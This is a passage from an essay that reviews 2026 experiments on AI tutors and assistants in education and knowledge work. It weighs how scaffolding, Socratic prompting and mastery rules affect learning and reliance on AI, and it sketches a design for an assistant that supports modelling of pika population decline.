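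The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer. People who got them solved about 66% of the final problems, compared with 60% for those who had AI without the messages. That gain, a third of a question, only brought them level with the people who had practised without AI, who solved 65%. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the reported p-value of 0.030 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06.

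The points didn't help. People who got them without the messages used the assistant less, but they had the lowest average of any group, at 58%. Maier and colleagues suggest that the points made people avoid the assistant in general without helping them decide when it would be useful. But the points weren't worth money, so the result is weak evidence about how people respond to pay.

The assistant did no clear harm even without the messages or the points, unlike in the similar fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues. The reason may be what the assistant did by default. Fewer than 40% of people with the plain assistant ever asked it for a complete answer, whereas in one of the earlier experiments most people said they mainly asked for answers. If so, changing an assistant's default behaviour would be a very easy intervention, but Maier and colleagues didn't compare defaults.

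Reading the messages must have taken some time, but the main results don't include how much. People who got the messages didn't rate the practice as taking more effort, though.

### What people do with the next assistant

Most researchers will keep using assistants, so it would be useful if a restrictive tutor taught habits that people kept when using an unrestricted one. Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, tested for this in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. They randomly assigned students to one of two tutors for three lab sessions over six weeks. The Socratic tutor responded with questions that led students towards a solution. The prompt-refinement tutor made students improve any request that was vague or merely asked for a solution before it answered.

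In the project that followed, 52 students chose to use a version of the chatbot with no tutoring built in. Of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor, 13 mainly sent this chatbot well-specified requests for understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 who had used the other tutor. Two of the Socratic group mainly sent vague debugging requests, compared with 8 of the others.

This is encouraging, but the study had no group without a tutor, so the Socratic tutor may have taught good habits or the other tutor may have taught bad ones. In the third lab session, students pasted in 17 of the prompt-refinement tutor's 35 suggested prompts unchanged, which gave them little practice in writing prompts. Which tutor students had used also didn't predict how well their project groups understood the theory in an oral exam, although groups with more understanding-seekers did better than groups with more debuggers.

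On the tests before and after the third lab, the Socratic group improved by 0.72 standard deviations more than the other group. But it had started 0.52 behind, so it finished only 0.20 ahead, and some of the improvement may just be an unusually low first score returning to normal. Each lab lasted 75 minutes, so the Socratic group couldn't take extra time, and its programs in the first session were 0.8 standard deviations worse. By the second session, the difference was no longer significant.

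Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, found a smaller effect of the same kind among 297 working adults. Everyone wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first, half of them used an interface that made them specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. They took about 28 minutes, compared with 16 for the others, and their briefs were slightly better, by 0.09 points on a scale from 1 to 4. For the second, everyone used the ordinary interface. The group that had started with the other interface still scored 0.07 points higher and took no longer than the rest.

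The AI was still available for the second brief, so that brief does not test unaided performance, but it is close to the situation that matters for someone who will keep her assistant. A follow-up survey three days later provides a little evidence about what people retained, though only about half of the participants answered it. Of the people who had used the special interface, 54% correctly recalled the topic of their second brief, compared with 38% of the others.

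Teaching people rules for using an ordinary chatbot would be cheaper than building a new one. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in a four-week statistics course at the University of Tehran. One group practised without AI, a second could use a chatbot freely, and a third had the same chatbot but was also trained to ask for reasoning and hints and to verify its output. In an exam without AI two weeks after the last quiz, the trained group averaged 70%, and the other two averaged 56%.

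Those averages come from only 37 students, whom the researchers had divided into groups by hand to balance their earlier scores, not at random. The researchers also moved four students between the two AI groups based on how those students had used the chatbot. Students who follow rules about studying are probably diligent in other ways, so regrouping could produce a gap even if the rules did nothing. Despite the regrouping, the differences in exam scores were not statistically significant. The guided students reported practising for about 87 minutes per topic, compared with 72 for those with unrestricted AI and 101 for those with none.

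The chat transcripts suggest that students found it easier to ask for explanations than to check them. The reasoning came before the final answer in all of the practice sessions by students classed as guided, compared with 22% of the sessions by unrestricted users. But only 41% of the guided sessions included any critical evaluation of the chatbot's output, compared with 30% of the unrestricted sessions.

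### Three correct answers in a row

People might also learn more from an assistant if they couldn't finish the task just by copying its answers. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Tennessee, who spent one mathematics lesson on a practice platform. Half had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a simple form of mastery learning. Separately, half had an AI tutor that led them through their mistakes step by step, while the others saw a worked solution.

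Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, the AI tutor raised the chance of getting the next question right after a mistake by 8.5 percentage points. It also added nearly three minutes to the time between a mistake and the next correct answer, so these pupils got through fewer questions in the lesson. A week later, they correctly answered 40.2% of questions on the first exercise they had practised, compared with 37.0% for those without the tutor (p = 0.065). Among pupils who didn't have to follow the rule, the tutor made almost no difference.

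On its own, without AI, the rule raised the share of pupils who got three questions right in a row by 28.7 percentage points and kept pupils on the first exercise for nearly seven minutes longer, but they did no better a week later. Luck could be part of the explanation, because a pupil with a 50% chance of getting each question right has a 51% chance of getting three in a row at some point in ten questions. An assistant that took a short run of good answers for mastery would often withdraw its help too early.

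### A trial of whether people can judge advice

These experiments tested whether people could fix code, do arithmetic or remember what they had studied. The trial that comes closest to testing appropriate reliance is the one by Xiong (2026), in *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice*, which enrolled 480 vocational students in 24 classes in Chongqing, China. It taught a five-step procedure for making decisions, called TRACE:

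- *Target* the decision.
- *Review* the evidence and what is uncertain.
- *Assess* the alternatives and their consequences.
- *Clarify* the criteria and trade-offs.
- *Execute*, evaluate and update.

Students practised on career decisions in four weekly 45-minute sessions. The prompts for each step shrank from full instructions in the first session to a brief cue by the last. Six classes had both TRACE and an AI assistant, six had only the AI, six had only TRACE, and six had neither. All the classes had the same amount of lesson time, so extra teaching couldn't account for any benefit from TRACE.

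After the support ended, the students who had trained with AI each judged the same ten pieces of AI advice. Some pieces were sound, while others contained a factual error, ignored a constraint, conflicted with the person's values or lacked enough information to justify a conclusion. To pass an item, a student had to respond suitably to the advice, reach a judgement that fitted the case and give an adequate explanation. A student who distrusted all the advice would therefore fail the sound items.

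The trial's registry entry gives no results, and Xiong doesn't appear to have published any as of early December 2026. Xiong registered the trial on August 30, more than three months after collecting the last data. According to the entry, an internal plan named the two main outcomes, and the scoring key became final on February 11, before recruitment. But the plan isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the analysis followed it.

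Attrition was uneven too. In the group with AI and TRACE, 114 of 120 students took the advice test, compared with 103 of 120 in the group with only AI. If both groups would have averaged 60% with everyone present, and the missing students would have averaged 30%, the remaining students would average 62% with TRACE and 65% without it. The procedure would then look slightly harmful even though it had no effect. Attrition on this scale could hide or create a small effect, but probably not a large one.

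Every class that used TRACE had prompts that faded, so even good results wouldn't show whether the fading helped.

### A design for the pika problem

One of VERA's example problems is the decline of the pika in the Rocky Mountains. The American pika, a small relative of the rabbit, lives among boulders on high slopes. An assistant for this problem could supply what a novice doesn't know about pikas and still leave most of the reasoning to her. The population figures below are invented.

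Before seeing anything from the assistant, the user writes down a possible cause and what it implies. She thinks hot summers stop pikas from gathering enough food, so fewer young survive. She predicts that 100 pikas will become 80 after one hot year, and is 70% confident in the cause. *Positioning Generative Artificial Intelligence in STEM Assessment* (2026) proposes starting a pendulum task in a similar way, by having students justify a prediction using physics.

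**The assistant supplies facts with their sources.** It tells her that pikas don't hibernate, that they survive the winter on stored plants, and that deep snow shelters them from the cold. Each fact links to the passage it came from. She hadn't thought of snow, just as the owl student hadn't thought of voles, so the assistant should include facts about survival that she didn't ask for, without adding snow to her diagram.

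Sources matter because confident mistakes can mislead novices. In a randomised trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found that misleading AI explanations made diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them. However, people may not follow links to sources, as the NASA scientists showed.

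**She chooses the relations and assumptions.** She uses the formula from the owl example, in which *N* animals become *N* × (1 + *b* − *d*) a year later, and sets both *b* and *d* at 0.5 for a normal year. In her heat model, a hot summer lowers *b* to 0.3. She then builds a rival model in which thin snow raises *d* to 0.7. She also has to write down what she is leaving out, such as pikas that move to another slope and predators.

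**The simulation tests the models.** If recent years have had both hot summers and thin snow, both models will fit the counts. The simulation can show her where they would disagree:

| Conditions | Heat model: pikas after one year | Snow model: pikas after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Hot summer, thin snow | 80 | 80 |
| Hot summer, deep snow | 80 | 100 |
| Cool summer, thin snow | 100 | 80 |

She now knows to look for a slope that had a hot summer followed by deep snow. A simulation like VERA's also involves chance. If each of 100 pikas has a 50% chance of surviving the year, the number of survivors has a standard deviation of 5. Two runs with identical settings will then differ by more than 7 survivors about a third of the time. The program should therefore run each model many times and display the spread, which might keep her from treating a single curve as the truth.

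How much help the assistant gives next depends on how well she does on a regular test without it. Every few weeks, she gets four short modelling results about other species, some sound and some flawed, and has to say which are which. She can use a library and a statistics program but not the assistant. Someone who guesses will get all four right 6% of the time, while someone who judges each result correctly 90% of the time will get all four right 66% of the time. If the assistant starts with a 50% estimate that she has that level of skill, and counts anything short of a perfect score as a fail, a pass raises the estimate to 91% and a fail lowers it to 27%.

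The assistant keeps the facts available whatever her score. It gradually stops prompting her to make a prediction, list assumptions and build a rival model, because she is meant to do these things on her own. If she misses a flaw, the assistant brings back the relevant prompt.

| Step | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Predict first | Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who produced ideas before using AI gained most on a later unaided task. Merely delaying an AI tutor didn't help in the study by Fischer and colleagues. | Some evidence, but mixed |
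| Sourced facts | Teng and colleagues found that false explanations do harm, not that sources prevent it. | Conjecture |
| Choosing relations and assumptions | The explanation gate helped, but its users explained the AI's choices instead of making their own. | Indirect evidence |
| Testing by simulation | VERA's students did slightly better at biology after using simulations, but not at questions about modelling. | Conjecture |
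| Checks that adjust the help | Success during practice was a poor guide in the mastery trial, which is a reason to check separately. It doesn't show that checks would improve judgement. | Conjecture |

Building such a tool looks feasible. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (Kadir, 2026) describes working software for adult learners that locks in the user's first answer before offering any coaching, records how the user tests their design, and then withdraws the coaching while they work on a new case. The software behaved as intended in 120 scripted runs, but Kadir has not yet tested whether anyone learns from it.

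A test of the whole pika design would have to be much larger than the study of the explanation gate. Researchers would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share who catch a flawed model.

### Would researchers put up with it?

People tend to avoid tools that make them work harder. In the explanation gate study, 72% of the people who had the gate called it annoying or an obstacle at first, and the robotics students with the Socratic tutor thought they learned less than those with other tutors did. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which half of 885 students switched off an AI tutor's restrictions as soon as they could.

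Hou and colleagues tested an adaptive tutor that might provoke less resistance. It asked a question about the next decision in a programming task, gave more help each time the learner failed to make progress, and cut back once she had dealt with the difficulty. It wrote code only after she had made the decision or it had run out of hints. The 131 adults in the experiment also used a tutor that built whatever they asked for and one that only asked questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated their frustration at 2.4 with the adaptive tutor, 2.0 with the one that built things on request and 2.7 with the one that only asked questions. The adaptive tutor gave away the full answer in 6% of sessions, compared with 16% for the question-only tutor.

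So a tool can require some thought without being as irritating as one that never helps. But people sent the adaptive tutor about 17 messages per task, compared with only 5 for the unrestricted one. The experiment didn't test people without help, and it included only those who finished all three tasks, so these figures leave out anyone who gave up in frustration.

The objection about pay is harder to answer. The explanation gate added 16 minutes to a programming task and lowered the rate of failed repairs by 38 percentage points. If one program in ten later needs a repair without AI, the gate would prevent one failed repair for every 26 programs, which would take about seven hours of extra work. If only one in a hundred does, preventing one failed repair would take about 70 hours. Because AI can now do most repairs, skipping the explanations may be sensible for an individual programmer.

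A laboratory or company has more reason to preserve its staff's judgement, because it will still need people who can check the assistant after any one project ends. It could count unaided checks as working time, as airlines do with pilots' simulator sessions, and require explanations only for work in which an unnoticed mistake would be expensive. The interface that Kewenig and colleagues tested is easier to justify because it improved the brief people were writing at the time, though the improvement was small given the 12 extra minutes it took.

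Withholding help can also make the work less accurate. In a field experiment on diagnosing lung cancer, He, Li and colleagues (2025) gave some of 336 medical students AI during training, some during diagnosis and some during both. Each use of AI improved accuracy, and students who had it during both were the most accurate. A hospital that took the AI away so that students could practise would be giving patients less accurate diagnoses.

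The pika design mostly avoids this by changing when the assistant helps. The user commits first, but she gets the facts before she decides anything that matters, and the unaided checks use old cases with known answers. She could also ask to see the assistant's model once she has built hers. If the models disagree and she has time, she should look for the slope where they predict different counts. If she has to decide today and the assistant has usually been right about such questions, she should probably go with its answer.
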